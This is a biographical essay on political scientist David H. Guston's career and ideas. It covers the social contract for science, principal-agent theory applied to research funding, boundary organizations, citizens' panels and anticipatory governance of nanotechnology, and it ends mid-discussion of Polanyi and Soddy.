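# David H. Guston: a career in science policy, from MIT to Arizona State University

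## Education and the argument about the social contract for science

David H. Guston is an American political scientist who studies how governments and publics can steer science and new technology. He is Foundation Professor and an associate vice provost at Arizona State University (ASU). His field, science policy, includes both government decisions about funding, overseeing and using research and the academic study of those decisions. Four ideas have shaped his career. The social contract for science is the supposed postwar American bargain in which scientists received public money and autonomy in return for honest, useful research. A boundary organization is an institution between politics and science that involves and is accountable to both sides. Anticipatory governance means building a society's capacity to manage a technology while people can still shape it. Responsible innovation is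 the effort to account for public values and likely consequences from the start of research.

The dates in this outline come from Guston's own curriculum vitae.

| Years | Position |
|---|---|
| 1987 | A.B., Yale University; summer internship at the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment |
| 1990–1992 | Research assistant, National Academy of Sciences |
| 1992–1994 | Predoctoral, then postdoctoral fellow, Harvard University; Ph.D. from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 1993 |
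| 1994–2004 | Rutgers University: assistant professor, with tenure from 2000; director of the public policy program from 2001 |
| 2000–2001 | Visiting scholar, Center for Science, Policy and Outcomes (CSPO), then part of Columbia University |
| 2005–present | Professor, ASU |
| 2005–2016 | Director, Center for Nanotechnology in Society at ASU |
| 2008–2020 | Co-director of CSPO, by then at ASU and renamed a Consortium |
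| 2015–2021 | Founding director, School for the Future of Innovation in Society, ASU |
| 2020–present | Associate vice provost, Global Futures Laboratory, ASU |

### Training

Guston earned honors at Yale in a special major called technology and society. The summer he graduated, he worked at the Office of Technology Assessment, which studied the likely effects of new technologies for Congress. He later spent about a year and a half at the National Academy of Sciences, the private body that advises the federal government on science, and earned his doctorate in political science at MIT under Eugene Skolnikoff.

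Guston's Harvard fellowships, at what is now the Belfer Center for Science and International Affairs, overlapped with the end of his doctorate. According to The Trebuchet's profile *David Guston*, he worked closely there with Lewis Branscomb on innovation policy and with William Clark on global environmental assessments. *Informed Legislatures* (1996), which he wrote with Branscomb and M. Jones, is about how state lawmakers cope with science. The subject bears directly on his theoretical work, which starts from the premise that lawmakers know much less about research than the people they pay to do it.

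His 394-page MIT thesis, *The social contract for science* (1993), is about Congress, the National Institutes of Health (NIH, the main federal funder of biomedical research) and the boundary between politics and science. Guston put the question behind this line of work most compactly in a 1996 paper, *Principal-agent theory and the structure of science policy*: how do nonscientists get scientists to do what citizens have decided? He returned to it in his book *Between Politics and Science* (2000), where he complained that students of science policy had worried too much about "how much?" and too little about "how?". Setting a budget doesn't ensure that anyone in government can tell what the money bought.

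### The problem of delegation

The analysis goes back to 1884, when the geologist and explorer John Wesley Powell testified to a congressional commission on government science. Powell said that researchers had to keep modifying their work as they did it, so the law could not directly control it. He concluded that government should leave scientists alone. Guston agreed with the observation, which he called the primary analytical fact of science policy, but rejected Powell's conclusion.

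To generalize the point, he borrowed principal-agent theory, a framework from economics for analyzing delegation. A principal who cannot do a task directly delegates it to an agent, who knows more about the task than the principal does. Voters delegate to representatives, representatives to agencies such as NIH, and agencies to the researchers who hold their grants. The gap in knowledge is unusually wide in basic research, where government is nearly the only buyer, universities are nearly the only sellers, and there is no market price by which the buyer can judge what the work ought to cost.

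Two problems follow, both named after problems in insurance. One is adverse selection, the difficulty of choosing the right agent when the principal knows too little about the candidates. In health insurance, the people most eager to buy are those who expect to fall ill, and they know more about their health than the insurer does. In research, an agency with many applications and one grant has trouble judging which laboratory is the most able or most nearly shares the agency's aims. Peer review is the usual remedy, though it is slightly odd for the agency to hand the choice to other members of the pool from which its agents come.

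Moral hazard arises after the principal has chosen an agent, when the principal cannot see well enough what the agent is doing. Fire insurance, for example, gives some owners a reason to commit arson. In research, a mild case is "bootstrapping", in which, as Guston described it, researchers reserve money meant for one project and spend it on another, usually a more exploratory one. Fabricating data is a serious case. Guston argued that the patron of research faces moral hazard over both integrity (whether the research is honest) and productivity (whether it yields what the public paid for). These two problems became the two halves of his account.

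Guston discussed adverse selection much less, arguing that a patron has to ask about integrity and productivity whichever agent it picks. He also gave a historical reason in the essay *Retiring the Social Contract for Science* (2000), where he wrote that peer review lacked broad consensus just after the Second World War and so could not have been a term of any bargain made then.

A principal can respond to moral hazard by monitoring the agent or by giving the agent a stake in the result. Guston illustrated both with *The Maltese Falcon*, Dashiell Hammett's detective novel. The rich man who wants the falcon cannot be sure that Sam Spade, once hired, will hand it over, so he offers a modest sum up front and a share of the sale. Later, everyone stays in Spade's apartment and watches one another until the statuette arrives. Similarly, royalties give government-funded inventors a stake in the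 result, and inspectors monitor scientists by investigating fraud.

### Trust and its end

On this account, the American government made little use of either device for about three decades after the war and relied on trust instead. Guston's evidence is a pair of reports: Vannevar Bush's *Science, The Endless Frontier* (1945), which commentators usually treat as the text of the social contract, and John Steelman's *Science and Public Policy* (1947). Neither mentions a social contract. Bush and Steelman differed over how to organize and fund research, but Guston found that they shared four assumptions: the federal government and the universities would be partners in basic research, scientists would be honest recipients of public money, results would pass easily into economic and other benefits, and politics and science would stay apart.

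On these assumptions, the government did not need to check scientists' integrity or productivity, the two halves of the moral hazard problem. Scientists would ensure integrity by policing one another, and productivity would follow from the "linear model", in which basic research leads to applied research, then to products, then to social benefit.

Guston's encyclopedia entry *Social Contract for Science* gives two possible sources for the phrase. In 1954 the political scientist Don K. Price wrote of a "master contract" between the government and scientific institutions that preserved the institutions' basic independence. In 1977 the sociologist Harriet Zuckerman described a social contract among scientists, who rely on one another's trustworthiness. Harvey Brooks, a physicist who had long written on science policy, later combined the two ideas, describing an arrangement in which society would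 receive widely diffused benefits and scientists would receive an unusual degree of autonomy and self-government.

Nobody signed the contract, and scholars have given quite different dates for its end. The same entry cites Bruce Smith, who held that it ended in the late 1960s as research funding fell and resumed in the 1980s, and Donald Stokes, who placed its collapse in the 1990s. Guston's test was whether government still assumed that integrity and productivity would come automatically. By that test, the contract survived the loyalty investigations of the 1950s, the arguments over NIH's accountability around 1960 and the alarm over genetic research in the 1970s, because these changed budgets and some procedures but not the assumption. This seems a better criterion than the level of funding, because a government can trust scientists and still give them less money. But Guston chose it for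 a contract he had himself reconstructed, so the date is only as reliable as his reconstruction.

The assumption about integrity was the first to give way, under pressure from cases of scientific misconduct that committees of both houses of Congress began to examine in the late 1970s and early 1980s. In testimony that Guston quoted, Philip Handler, then head of the National Academy of Sciences, assured Congress that it need not worry about misconduct and that scientists dealt with it in "an effective, democratic, and self-correcting mode". It is hard to establish how they had actually dealt with it. Guston opened the book's chapter *Assuring the Integrity of Research* with a quotation from Richard Riseberg, chief counsel of the Public Health Service, who had heard that in earlier days an NIH director would make a phone call or two and the offender "disappeared from the map of science". Riseberg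 added that he did not know whether this had ever happened, but he had evidently found no formal procedure to describe instead.

Congress first required universities to have policies for handling allegations. Representative John Dingell was not convinced that this was enough, and he then pressed NIH into setting up an office to oversee investigations.

Congress began to doubt the assumption about productivity at about the same time. American economic performance was declining, and Congress suspected that discoveries made with public money were not reaching industry. Two laws of 1980, the Stevenson-Wydler and Bayh-Dole Acts, and a third in 1986 moved intellectual property rights from the government toward the institutions and researchers that had done the work. Universities and federal laboratories opened offices to patent and license inventions. The government had begun to monitor and reward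 results, as principal-agent theory recommends. It had done neither under the old arrangement. Guston called the new arrangement "collaborative assurance" because scientists and nonscientists now worked together, in offices such as the two he had studied at NIH, to show that research was honest and useful. He wanted more of this collaboration, and he thought that calls to renew the social contract distracted people from a policy that was already twenty years old.

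Guston sounded less settled in 1994, when he published both "The Demise of the Social Contract for Science" and, with the social psychologist Kenneth Keniston, "Updating the Social Contract for Science". By 2000 he had concluded that the contract had ended.

### Two objections from 2000

Guston's essay appeared in the magazine *Issues in Science and Technology*, in the same issue as a more sweeping attack on the idea, *Beyond the Social Contract Myth* (2000), by the philosophers Robert Frodeman and Carl Mitcham. They argued that contract language was wrong for science in any period. A contract, they said, presumes separate parties with divergent goals who owe each other nothing beyond its terms, whereas scientists are already citizens, with obligations to one another and to everyone else before any bargain is made. They compared the scientist with the physician, who must leave home on Christmas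 morning if a patient worsens, and whose relation to the patient no fee can fully express. They also objected that, in practice, a contract about public money has no bearing on privately funded science, and so reduces a question such as whether human cloning is good to whether taxpayers should fund it. They wanted scientists and citizens to deliberate about the common good instead. Scientists would tell communities about planned research, let them help define its goals, and report results where nonspecialists could follow them.

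Frodeman and Mitcham agreed with Guston that nobody should renew the contract. They were not responding to him, but their argument also applies to his use of principal-agent theory. That theory is a theory of contracts, as Guston acknowledged, and it too begins with two parties whose interests may diverge. Replacing trust with monitoring and incentives keeps the view of the relationship that Frodeman and Mitcham objected to.

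The common good does not remove the difficulty Guston began with, however. A scientist devoted to it still knows more than the public about what goes on in the laboratory, and may still be careless or mistaken about what will prove useful. Guston made nearly this point when he wrote that even agents who share the principal's goals might do sloppy work. It is also unclear who should define the common good. In *Forum* (2000), a set of letters in the magazine's next issue, the philosopher Kristin Shrader-Frechette warned that people who impose their own view of it can oppress others, and that the equal rights supported by social contract theory protect against this. She added that hardly any contract theorist thinks an explicit agreement has to have taken place, which weakens the objection that nobody ever signed one. René von Schomberg, of the European Commission, doubted that citizens of a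 modern pluralist society could agree on a common good in any substantial case. Frodeman and Mitcham give a fuller account of what scientists owe, but Guston's is more useful to an official deciding whether to renew a grant.

James Savage, a political scientist at the University of Virginia, worried instead about scientists' power relative to the government. In his letter he argued that the contract, whatever its origins, had given academic scientists "an intellectual defense against arbitrary and purely politically motivated patronage". It let them speak as the government's equals, whereas Guston's vocabulary made them its agents. If scientists gave up the language of a contract, Savage warned, nothing guaranteed that collaborative assurance would replace it. The government might use its full authority, and future overseers might be far less benign than the office for research misconduct.

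Savage also disputed the history. He wrote that federal grants had always carried external controls such as financial audits, and that the misconduct office had punished very few people compared with the thousands of grants awarded each year. The audits somewhat weaken the idea that government never checked, but they show only whether a university spent the money as it said it would, not whether the data are real. The small number of punishments is also weak evidence against Guston, because he claimed that government had stopped assuming honesty, which it can do without finding much dishonesty.

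The political warning has held up better. The magazine's editor, Lisa Margonelli, returned to the exchange in *No Longer Free of Strings* (2025), after the federal government had cut science funding and cast doubt on scientific findings, and judged the contract "clearly defunct". By July 2026, contributors to the magazine's collection *Perspectives on Science's "Social Contract"* were discussing who should direct federal research money after the firing of the National Science Board, which oversees the National Science Foundation. This is close to what Savage feared from a principal that exercises its full prerogatives. But the old language would not necessarily have prevented it, since scientists had gone on using that language for twenty-five years despite Guston's advice. The philosopher Heather Douglas told Margonelli that the contract was a useful myth that worked as a shield, but that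 "a shield can also turn into a weapon", and that the myth had corroded relations between science, politics and the public.

Harvey Brooks, whose definition Guston had used, also wrote to the magazine in 2000. He accepted nearly all of the history but objected to the word "collaborative". He compared the line between politics and science to a disputed border between sovereign nations, with politicians meddling in the details of research and scientists presenting policy conclusions as though they followed directly from the data. Guston's account also includes conflict, since he credits hostile congressional hearings with leading to the new offices. But he is more hopeful than Brooks about what happens afterward, and events since 2025 support Brooks's view.

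### The question again, 2025 to 2027

Guston returned to the subject in a talk in Washington on October 8, 2025, at a CSPO event on the outcomes of university research. He said there had been "an avalanche of opinions" on the need for a new social contract since the start of the new administration, and his own proposal was a list of questions. ASU News, the university's outlet, reported the talk in *Rethinking research impact* (2025).

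He called the list an "impact catechism", after the Heilmeier Catechism, a set of eight questions about a project's context, cost and effort that the US defense research agency DARPA made famous. Guston's eight questions are all about effects. He asks researchers what kinds of impact they want, how broad and deep it should be, and for which audience. He then asks by what causal route the impact will come about, and which people or networks connect the results to it. He also asks how the researchers are creating opportunities for impact, how they are tracking it along the way and, finally, how they will tell the story of their impact "with humility and accuracy". The list is meant to get researchers to consider these questions before the work begins, while the answers can still change what they do.

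As an invented example of how that might happen, suppose a chemistry group plans a cheap paper strip that detects lead in tap water. The chemists name households as their audience. When asked for the causal route, they say that a family will see the strip change color and have the pipe replaced. But many of the families are tenants, who cannot replace a pipe, so the route runs through landlords and city inspectors. When asked about networks, the chemists consult the inspectors, who explain that they can act only on a dated numerical reading. The group now has to design something that produces one. It would track impact by counting replaced pipes rather than strips sold, and an accurate final story would mention that the city had already planned to replace some of them.

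Some attendees called the presentation a "quite radical critique". Sarah Rovito, of the National Academies, asked why the social contract for universities should be reopened now. Guston replied that the university research community had been off track since the 1980s because it had not been explicit about the value it delivers or built institutions to maximize that value.

The reply is barely compatible with the 2000 essay, which treats the 1980s as the years when a better policy began. Guston had already complained in 2000 that the new policy held "still-narrow concepts of integrity and productivity", and argued that productive research meant more than patents and licenses. He later appears to have concluded that the narrow concepts prevailed. The catechism is an attempt at broader ones, but it has a weakness under his own theory. The researchers answer the questions themselves and still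 know more than their funders, so a funder who reads a fluent account of impact is again relying on the researcher's honesty. ASU News reported no trial of the questions, so the claim that they increase impact remains a conjecture.

A clearer account of benefits also might not help universities politically. On November 20, 2025, Guston joined Douglas and others on an online panel, *Was Science's Social Contract "Just a Myth"?*. In the audience chat, David Goldston wrote that science was "collateral damage" in ideological attacks on universities and the federal government that had little to do with the shortcomings under discussion. If Goldston is right, the catechism may still improve research, but it will do little to protect the budget.

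Guston now leads a longer-range project on the same institutions, Arizona State University's *Futures of the Research University*, which aims to develop a shared vision for American research universities in 2050 and beyond. The university argues that people who want to renew the social contract tend to avoid describing the infrastructure, culture and practices needed for the renewal to last. The team will first review the literature and conduct interviews. In spring 2027 it plans a two-day workshop at The New York Academy of Sciences, where participants will write scenarios of universities they would want and then look for ways to get there. Afterward the team intends to produce policy guidance, short stories, storyboards, videos and podcasts. The external partners come from Cornell University, the University of Pittsburgh and the Academy. ASU is still recruiting other partners and seeking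 philanthropic funding, and it will add an online course for university leaders only if it finds the resources.

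## Rutgers and the idea of the boundary organization

During his decade at Rutgers, Guston rose from assistant professor to director of the public policy program. According to The Trebuchet, he also helped create the university's master's program in public policy. Much of his work there concerned who should check scientists' honesty and usefulness once the government stops taking them on trust, a question that monitoring and incentives leave open. Scientists and politicians will each be wary of a checker who works for the other side, so Guston's answer was an organization that works for both.

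### What a boundary organization is

The idea of the boundary organization grew out of "boundary work", the sociologist Thomas Gieryn's term for the ways people draw and defend the line between science and everything else. On this view, people place the line case by case, often with something to gain, and no fixed method or set of norms determines where it falls. A toxicologist does boundary work, for example, by telling an agency that only scientists should decide what dose of a chemical is safe.

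Sheila Jasanoff, who studies science in law and regulation, examined the scientific advisory committees of American regulatory agencies. She found that policy making went more easily when participants blurred the line between science and politics than when they insisted on a clean one, but her cases gave no rule for how much blurring was too much. In *Boundary Organizations in Environmental Policy and Science*, Guston (2001) named two dangers, the politicization of science and the "scientification" of politics. He granted that science already contains values and politics already contains reasoning. His concern was that one would copy the other's norms without reflection, as researchers would if they settled a factual dispute by bargaining.

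Sociologists had already identified some things that help keep the boundary between science and politics stable. A boundary object is something that people on both sides can use for their own purposes without giving up their separate identities. Guston's usual example is a patent, which a scientist can use to establish priority or earn money and a politician can count as evidence that research is productive. A "standardized package" also changes what people on both sides do, as a model agreement for joint research between government scientists and private firms might. Guston thought both were fragile because they depend entirely on consent. Patents, for example, measure productivity only if researchers file them and politicians accept the count.

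*Report of the Workshop on Boundary Organizations in Environmental Policy and Science* (Guston, Clark and colleagues, 2000) gives the fullest definition of a boundary organization, using three criteria. The organization gives people the opportunity, and sometimes the incentive, to create and use boundary objects and standardized packages. It involves people from both politics and science, along with professionals who often mediate between them. It also has a distinct line of accountability to each side. In principal-agent terms, it is one agent with two principals. Guston (1999), in *Stabilizing the Boundary between US Politics and Science*, had argued that such an organization stabilizes the boundary by serving both principals successfully, while its staff keep renegotiating the details in their routine work.

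An ordinary advisory committee usually falls short of these criteria, even though it may include scientists and officials and its members may do a great deal of boundary work. An agency typically appoints the committee, sets its questions and decides what to do with the answers, while the scientific community has no comparable control over it. A committee would come closer to Guston's definition if scientific societies could appoint and recall its members.

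His model for dual accountability was the Office of Technology Assessment, where he had been an intern. Both parties sat on its governing board, so its staff had good reason to write reports that either party could use. Answering to both kept the office neutral, but Congress abolished it in 1995, primarily, in Guston's view, as a sacrifice to budget cutting.

*Principal–agent theory and research policy* (Braun and Guston, 2003) also describes a more formal argument for an organization in the middle, based on a game that Barend van der Meulen analyzed in 1998. The government can trust scientists or monitor them, and scientists can comply with its wishes or not. No combination lasts. If the government trusts scientists, they are tempted to do as they please, which gives it a reason to monitor them. When monitored, they comply, so monitoring starts to look like a waste of money and the government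 goes back to trusting them. Cooperation becomes possible if both sides expect a long relationship, and van der Meulen thought funding agencies could help sustain it by balancing the two sides' interests.

Braun and Guston gave boundary organizations the same stabilizing function, which makes the concept look less novel. But in his book, Guston had argued that earlier accounts described the role of funding agencies too narrowly. He was interested in what agency staff and outside scientists make together.

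### The two offices

The Office of Research Integrity (ORI) succeeded the office that Representative Dingell had pressed NIH into creating. It oversaw universities' investigations of misconduct and could conduct its own when necessary. This gave politicians evidence that somebody was watching how researchers behaved, and it protected scientists from direct political meddling, since a congressional committee had less reason to investigate laboratories itself. ORI also advised universities and studied what happened to whistleblowers and to people who had been falsely accused. By 2000 it had lost the authority to open its own investigations.

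The NIH Office of Technology Transfer (OTT) dealt with productivity. Its lawyers, scientists, and marketing and licensing specialists helped researchers in NIH's own laboratories patent their inventions and find companies to license them. Guston's book gives the example of a patent on a genetically modified bacterium. The researcher wants it as proof that, after years of work, they made the discovery first, while a policy maker sees the prospect of a commercial drug and treats that kind of research more generously as the patents accumulate. The office gave politicians patents, licenses and royalties to count, and gave researchers extra income, laboratory resources and connections.

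This is the collaborative assurance that Guston recommended in his essay for *Issues in Science and Technology*. Neither side could have supplied it alone, because Congress no longer accepted scientists' word but could not judge a laboratory notebook without their help.

The account fits OTT better than ORI. Researchers gained something they wanted from OTT, whereas ORI mainly protected them from a threat that politicians themselves had posed. Guston's measure of success is also a problem. He held that a boundary organization succeeds when it pleases both principals, and that its success can then be "taken as the stability of the boundary". On that reading, the claim that successful boundary organizations stabilize the boundary is close to true by definition. Testing it would require a separate measure of stability, such as how often Congress holds hostile hearings on research.

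These two cases are the core of *Between Politics and Science*. The bookseller Powell's reprinted a review that called the book a "timely framework" in view of the government's interest in technology after the attacks of September 11, 2001. The Don K. Price Award, which the book won in 2002, is better evidence of its standing, since booksellers choose favorable reviews and a timely argument may still be wrong. Guston's curriculum vitae, *David H. Guston*, from Arizona State University, describes the award as a prize for the best book on science, technology and politics of the previous three years. It is given by a section of the American Political Science Association whose program Guston had chaired in 2000.

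### Beyond NIH

In December 1999 Guston brought colleagues from Harvard and elsewhere to Rutgers to see whether the concept worked in environmental policy. They looked at five candidate organizations, and Guston described the exercise as "a plausibility probe" rather than a formal test.

David Cash of Harvard examined agricultural extension, the system that carries university research to farmers, in the region above the shrinking High Plains aquifer. Extension offered a very clear case of double accountability. A county extension educator works for the state's agricultural college, but an elected county committee helps set the educator's priorities and can recommend that the college hire or fire the educator. Educators also helped farmers and scientists build computer models of crops and groundwater. Farmers supplied realistic inputs and scientists supplied the hydrology, and neither group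 alone could have produced a model that was both relevant and credible. Cash drew on more than 80 interviews and a survey of 220 extension agents. He concluded that the case supported the hypothesis that such systems lead to more effective management, although it is easier to show that extension fits the definition of a boundary organization than to show that it affected the aquifer.

The Health Effects Institute was a harder case. The Environmental Protection Agency and the car industry, which distrusted each other's research on air pollution, funded it in equal shares of about $3 million. Its independent board, under the former Watergate prosecutor Archibald Cox, gave it instant credibility. But in 1993 a National Academy of Sciences review found that its research was of high quality but lacked relevance and timeliness. The reviewers advised it to insist less on balanced funding, although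 that balance had helped make it acceptable to both sponsors. Moreover, the sponsors were a regulator and the industry it regulates, which do not correspond neatly to politics and science.

That problem grows in international bodies. *Nondemarcated Spaces of Knowledge-Informed Policy Making*, an article on the concept's use in international relations, objects that scientists, policy makers and other interested groups interact across social spaces that do not match the international organizations scholars try to fit them into. The Subsidiary Body for Scientific and Technological Advice, one of the five workshop cases, serves the UN climate convention, where the political side consists of many governments, so it has far more than two principals to please. William Clark, who led the Harvard project behind the workshop, reported that participants in UN negotiations over the ozone layer presumed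 that scientific information reflected the political interests of the country that produced it.

The article's other objection, in the same abstract, is that "co-production", the idea that people create knowledge and social order together, rests on weak assumptions. In its view, politics is likely to intrude on science more often than the reverse. Guston had already offered a kind of answer at the workshop. He admitted that both intrusions were slippery slopes, but argued that a boundary organization slides down neither because "it is tethered to both". This works only if the two sides pull about equally hard, which the article disputes.

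Guston's later work relied less on a single kind of organization. He co-authored *Toward a general theory of boundary work* (Clark, Tomich and colleagues, 2010), a study of natural resource programs in the CGIAR, an international agricultural research network. The paper recommended more support, of different kinds, for "multiple forms of boundary work". This broadens the idea of the boundary organization but does not directly answer the objection about unequal power.

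### The citizens' panel

In his *Issues* essay, Guston also named consensus conferences as a way for ordinary people to take part in collaborative assurance. In a consensus conference, a small panel of lay citizens questions experts on a technical issue and writes a joint statement. The Danish Board of Technology, which advises Denmark's parliament, developed the method in 1987. The first American consensus conference, on "Telecommunications and the Future of Democracy", took place at Tufts University on April 2–4, 1997.

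*Evaluating the Impact of the First U.S. Citizens' Panel* (Guston, 1998) describes the panel's design. Student volunteers called about 1,000 random telephone numbers in the Boston area and found 125 potential participants. Nine of the fifteen panelists came from these calls, and the organizers recruited the other six through posters and community groups to make the panel more diverse. Panelists received $100 a day. They spent two weekends preparing, chose their own subtopics and heard from sixteen experts, six of whom also sat on the twelve-member steering committee. They then wrote a four-page statement and presented it to the press. The project cost about $64,000.

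The organizers left out an important part of the Danish method, in which the panel cross-examines all the experts together. Richard Sclove, who directed one of the sponsors, the Loka Institute, called this "an unfortunate omission" in *Telecommunications and the future of democracy*, because cross-examination lets lay people play experts off against one another. Guston attributed the omission largely to a lack of money to keep the experts there.

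There was no money for an evaluation either, so Guston volunteered his graduate class. Seven to nine months after the panel, the students interviewed 37 people, including 14 of the 15 panelists. Evaluators of policy analysis already looked for effects on decisions and on the thinking of influential people. Guston added two categories for learning, since a panel might teach the people involved something even if it changed no law.

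| Kind of impact | What would count | What Guston found |
|---|---|---|
| Actual impact | A change in a law, regulation, budget or other public decision | None |
| General thinking | New agendas, vocabulary or ways of framing a problem among policy elites | Little or nothing on telecommunications; some interest in citizens' panels among federal agencies and foundations |
| Training of knowledgeable personnel | Learning by experts and organizers | 3 of 20 learned about telecommunications; 11 of 20 learned about citizen participation |
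| Interaction with lay knowledge | Learning by panelists and the wider public | 9 of 14 panelists learned "a lot" or "some" about telecommunications; press coverage was slight |

The finding of no actual impact is the firmest because everyone agreed on it, including organizers who would have liked to report one. The learning is less certain because the students asked people whether they had learned anything, but nobody had tested them before and after, and the selection process probably favored civic-minded panelists. Some of the enthusiasm was also secondhand. One steering committee member had "no doubt" that the panelists felt more empowered, but only four of the fourteen said they felt more able to influence public decisions.

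Guston attributed the lack of policy impact partly to the panelists' choices. The staff had briefed them on upcoming legislation, but they chose to discuss other things. Their statement was broad, and Congress had already passed a major telecommunications law in 1996. The panel also lacked a client, or, in the terms of his other work, a political principal. Only two people with ties to the federal government took part, and nobody in government had asked for the results. Guston recommended closer ties to officials, a narrower question and more time to write. All fourteen panelists said they would be very likely to serve again, but he warned that continuing to hold such panels without seeking an impact would be "a cruel hoax on the participants".

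### The route to Arizona

Guston's professional standing rose quickly after the book. He was North American editor of the journal *Science and Public Policy* from 2001 to 2009. He also became a fellow of the American Association for the Advancement of Science. Carnegie Mellon University's short biography, *David H. Guston*, dates his election to 2002, while his curriculum vitae lists his induction in 2003. Both can be right if the induction followed the election. In 2002 he served on a National Academy of Engineering committee whose recommendations led to the academy's Center for Engineering, Ethics, and Society.

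Guston's move west began with a sabbatical at the Center for Science, Policy and Outcomes (CSPO) in Washington from August 2000 to July 2001, the year after his tenure decision. Michael Crow, then executive vice provost of Columbia University, had founded the center in 1999, with Daniel Sarewitz as director, according to the School for the Future of Innovation in Society's *SFIS Annual Report 2015-2016*. The Trebuchet describes Guston as helping Sarewitz launch the center, though by the annual report's dating it was already about a year old when he arrived. Guston and Sarewitz went on to propose "real-time technology assessment", the study of a technology's social effects while research is still under way, and to run a symposium for younger science policy scholars, funded by the National Science Foundation.

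Crow became president of ASU in 2002. CSPO later moved to Arizona too and became the Consortium for Science, Policy and Outcomes. Guston was by then planning a center for responsible innovation at Rutgers, with a university grant of $1,000. In January 2005 he joined Sarewitz at ASU as a professor and as the consortium's associate director.

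## The Center for Nanotechnology in Society and anticipatory governance

Guston arrived in Arizona during a competition for a much larger center than the one he had been planning at Rutgers. The call for proposals, the National Science Foundation (NSF)'s *Nanoscale Science and Engineering (NSE)* (2004), set a deadline of November 2004 for preliminary proposals. Full proposals were due on March 1, 2005, about two months after he started work at ASU. Among other things, the NSF wanted a "Center for Nanotechnology in Society". Nanotechnology is the making of materials and devices by controlling matter at scales up to about 100 nanometers, a ten-millionth of a meter.

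### Why the government paid for social research

Guston (2010), in *The Anticipatory Governance of Emerging Technologies*, traced the competition to the 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act of 2003. The act set up a program of research on nanotechnology's societal dimensions and required NSF's large nanotechnology centers to address them. It also called for scientists to integrate societal concerns into their research, and for regular public input into decisions. The U.S. Code (2018) requires integration only "insofar as possible", but it names citizens' panels and consensus conferences as ways to get public input. This provision matched Guston's experience, since he had evaluated the first American consensus conference. ASU's proposal cited the law and promised both public engagement and integration.

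Congress had mixed motives. The same act promoted rapid commercial development, and lawmakers knew that public concern could keep a new technology from being adopted. NSF also had an administrative reason. Its senior adviser for nanotechnology, Mihail Roco, said in Physics Today's *NSF centers to study societal impact of nanotechnology* (2006) that the foundation had created 24 large centers and networks in the field since 2000 and wanted to "connect the fragments" of work on societal questions.

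NSF first expected to fund one center at about $13 million. It then split the money, giving ASU $6.2 million and the University of California, Santa Barbara, $5 million for 2005 to 2010, with smaller grants to Harvard and the University of South Carolina. Guston became director of the Center for Nanotechnology in Society at ASU (CNS-ASU) in October 2005. NSF renewed the award in October 2010 with another $6.5 million, and the renewal ran until August 2015, according to Guston's curriculum vitae.

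These sums were large for social science but small next to the roughly $1 billion a year the federal government was spending on nanotechnology. Guston (2012), in *The Pumpkin or the Tiger?*, put social science and ethics at less than one percent of that federal investment.

### Real-time technology assessment

The center's research plan came from a paper Guston wrote at Rutgers with Daniel Sarewitz, who became a co-investigator at the center. In *Real-time technology assessment*, Guston and Sarewitz (2002) complained that technology assessment usually advised legislatures about how to respond to innovations that scientists and firms had already produced. They proposed building assessment into the research itself, with nanotechnology as their example. The table compares the four components of their method with the closest programs at the center.

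| Component in 2002 | What the researchers do | Nearest program at CNS-ASU |
|---|---|---|
| Analogical case studies | Study how people responded to earlier technologies, such as genetically modified crops | No separate program |
| Research program mapping | Use publications, text-mining and interviews to learn who is working on what | Research and Innovation Systems Analysis |
| Communication and early warning | Follow media coverage and survey public hopes, fears and knowledge | Public Opinion and Values |
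| Technology assessment and choice | Write scenarios, discuss them with scientists and lay people, and record what changes | Anticipation and Deliberation; Reflexivity and Integration |

One of their examples was an idea for cleaning the air with zeolites, crystals whose tiny pores can trap chosen pollutants. Researchers might one day release microscopic zeolites into the air to do this. People would presumably welcome cleaner air but might worry about breathing in the crystals. Surveys would reveal that worry while the chemists were still designing the material. Social scientists would then write a scenario of its effects, and chemists and lay people would work out alternatives together. Finally, the social scientists would record whether the chemists changed their questions and whether one of the alternatives came about.

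Guston and Sarewitz proposed the testable hypothesis that deliberation will lead researchers to make choices that increase desirable effects and reduce undesirable ones. But a laboratory can change direction for many reasons, such as a failed experiment or a new grant, and their outline included no comparison laboratory without deliberation.

The center's second set of programs, called thematic clusters, applied these methods to particular subjects. ASU had proposed four clusters, but when NSF halved the expected budget, the center kept privacy and human identity and dropped equity and environmental health and safety. It later replaced the privacy cluster with a new one on equity, and after 2010 it replaced human identity with "nano in the city", which covered urban design and materials.

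Other universities shared the work. ASU's announcement, *Scientists to assess societal implications of nanotechnology* (2005), named five partners, including Rutgers. By 2012, according to CNS-ASU's *Annual Report for the Period September 15, 2011 to September 14, 2012* (2012), the collaboration consisted of ASU, the Georgia Institute of Technology and the University of Wisconsin–Madison. Alan Porter of Georgia Tech had developed the mapping component for the 2002 paper.

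### Anticipation without prediction

In 2002 Guston and Sarewitz wrote that the development of technology was "largely unpredictable, and thus not subject to anticipatory governance". Within a few years, "anticipatory governance" had become the name of the center's strategy. Guston still did not think technology was predictable, but he now distinguished anticipation from prediction.

*Understanding 'anticipatory governance'* (2014) contains Guston's standard definition of the term, "a broad-based capacity extended through society" that can use many kinds of information to manage "emerging knowledge-based technologies while such management is still possible". Guston used "governance" to mean much more than government. He included licenses, liability rules, technical standards, codes of conduct, public protest and choices inside the laboratory, all of which he placed between the extremes of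 simply going ahead with a technology and banning it.

Guston derived "anticipation" from Latin roots meaning "beforehand" and "to take into possession", and related it to "capacity". An anticipating society can deal with several possible futures without knowing which one is coming. The 2002 paper had already given hurricanes as an example. Nobody can forecast an individual hurricane far in advance, but building codes, land-use plans and emergency plans greatly reduce the damage. This approach requires constant monitoring and a willingness to make small decisions and correct them.

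Guston defends the distinction most fully in *The Pumpkin or the Tiger?*, through a historical comparison of two chemists, Michael Polanyi and Frederick Soddy. Polanyi, who later turned to philosophy, held that society cannot steer science because science advances unpredictably and its practical results are doubly unpredictable. As evidence, his 1962 essay described a BBC radio program from January 1945 in which a listener asked about technical uses of Einstein's theory of relativity. By Polanyi's account, neither he nor Bertrand Russell could think of any. The first atomic bomb exploded a few months later. If they could not foresee the bomb then, Polanyi reasoned, Einstein could not possibly have taken it into account decades before.

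But Soddy had imagined something of the kind long before 1945. He had worked with Ernest Rutherford on radioactive decay and seems to have been the first to write of "atomic energy", in 1903. He did not know how the energy could be released or controlled. At first he expected it to change the world for the better. Then, in 1914, H. G. Wells dedicated *The World Set Free*, a novel that depicts atomic warfare, to Soddy's popular book on radium. That October, Soddy warned his students at Aberdeen that the research could serve evil as well as good.

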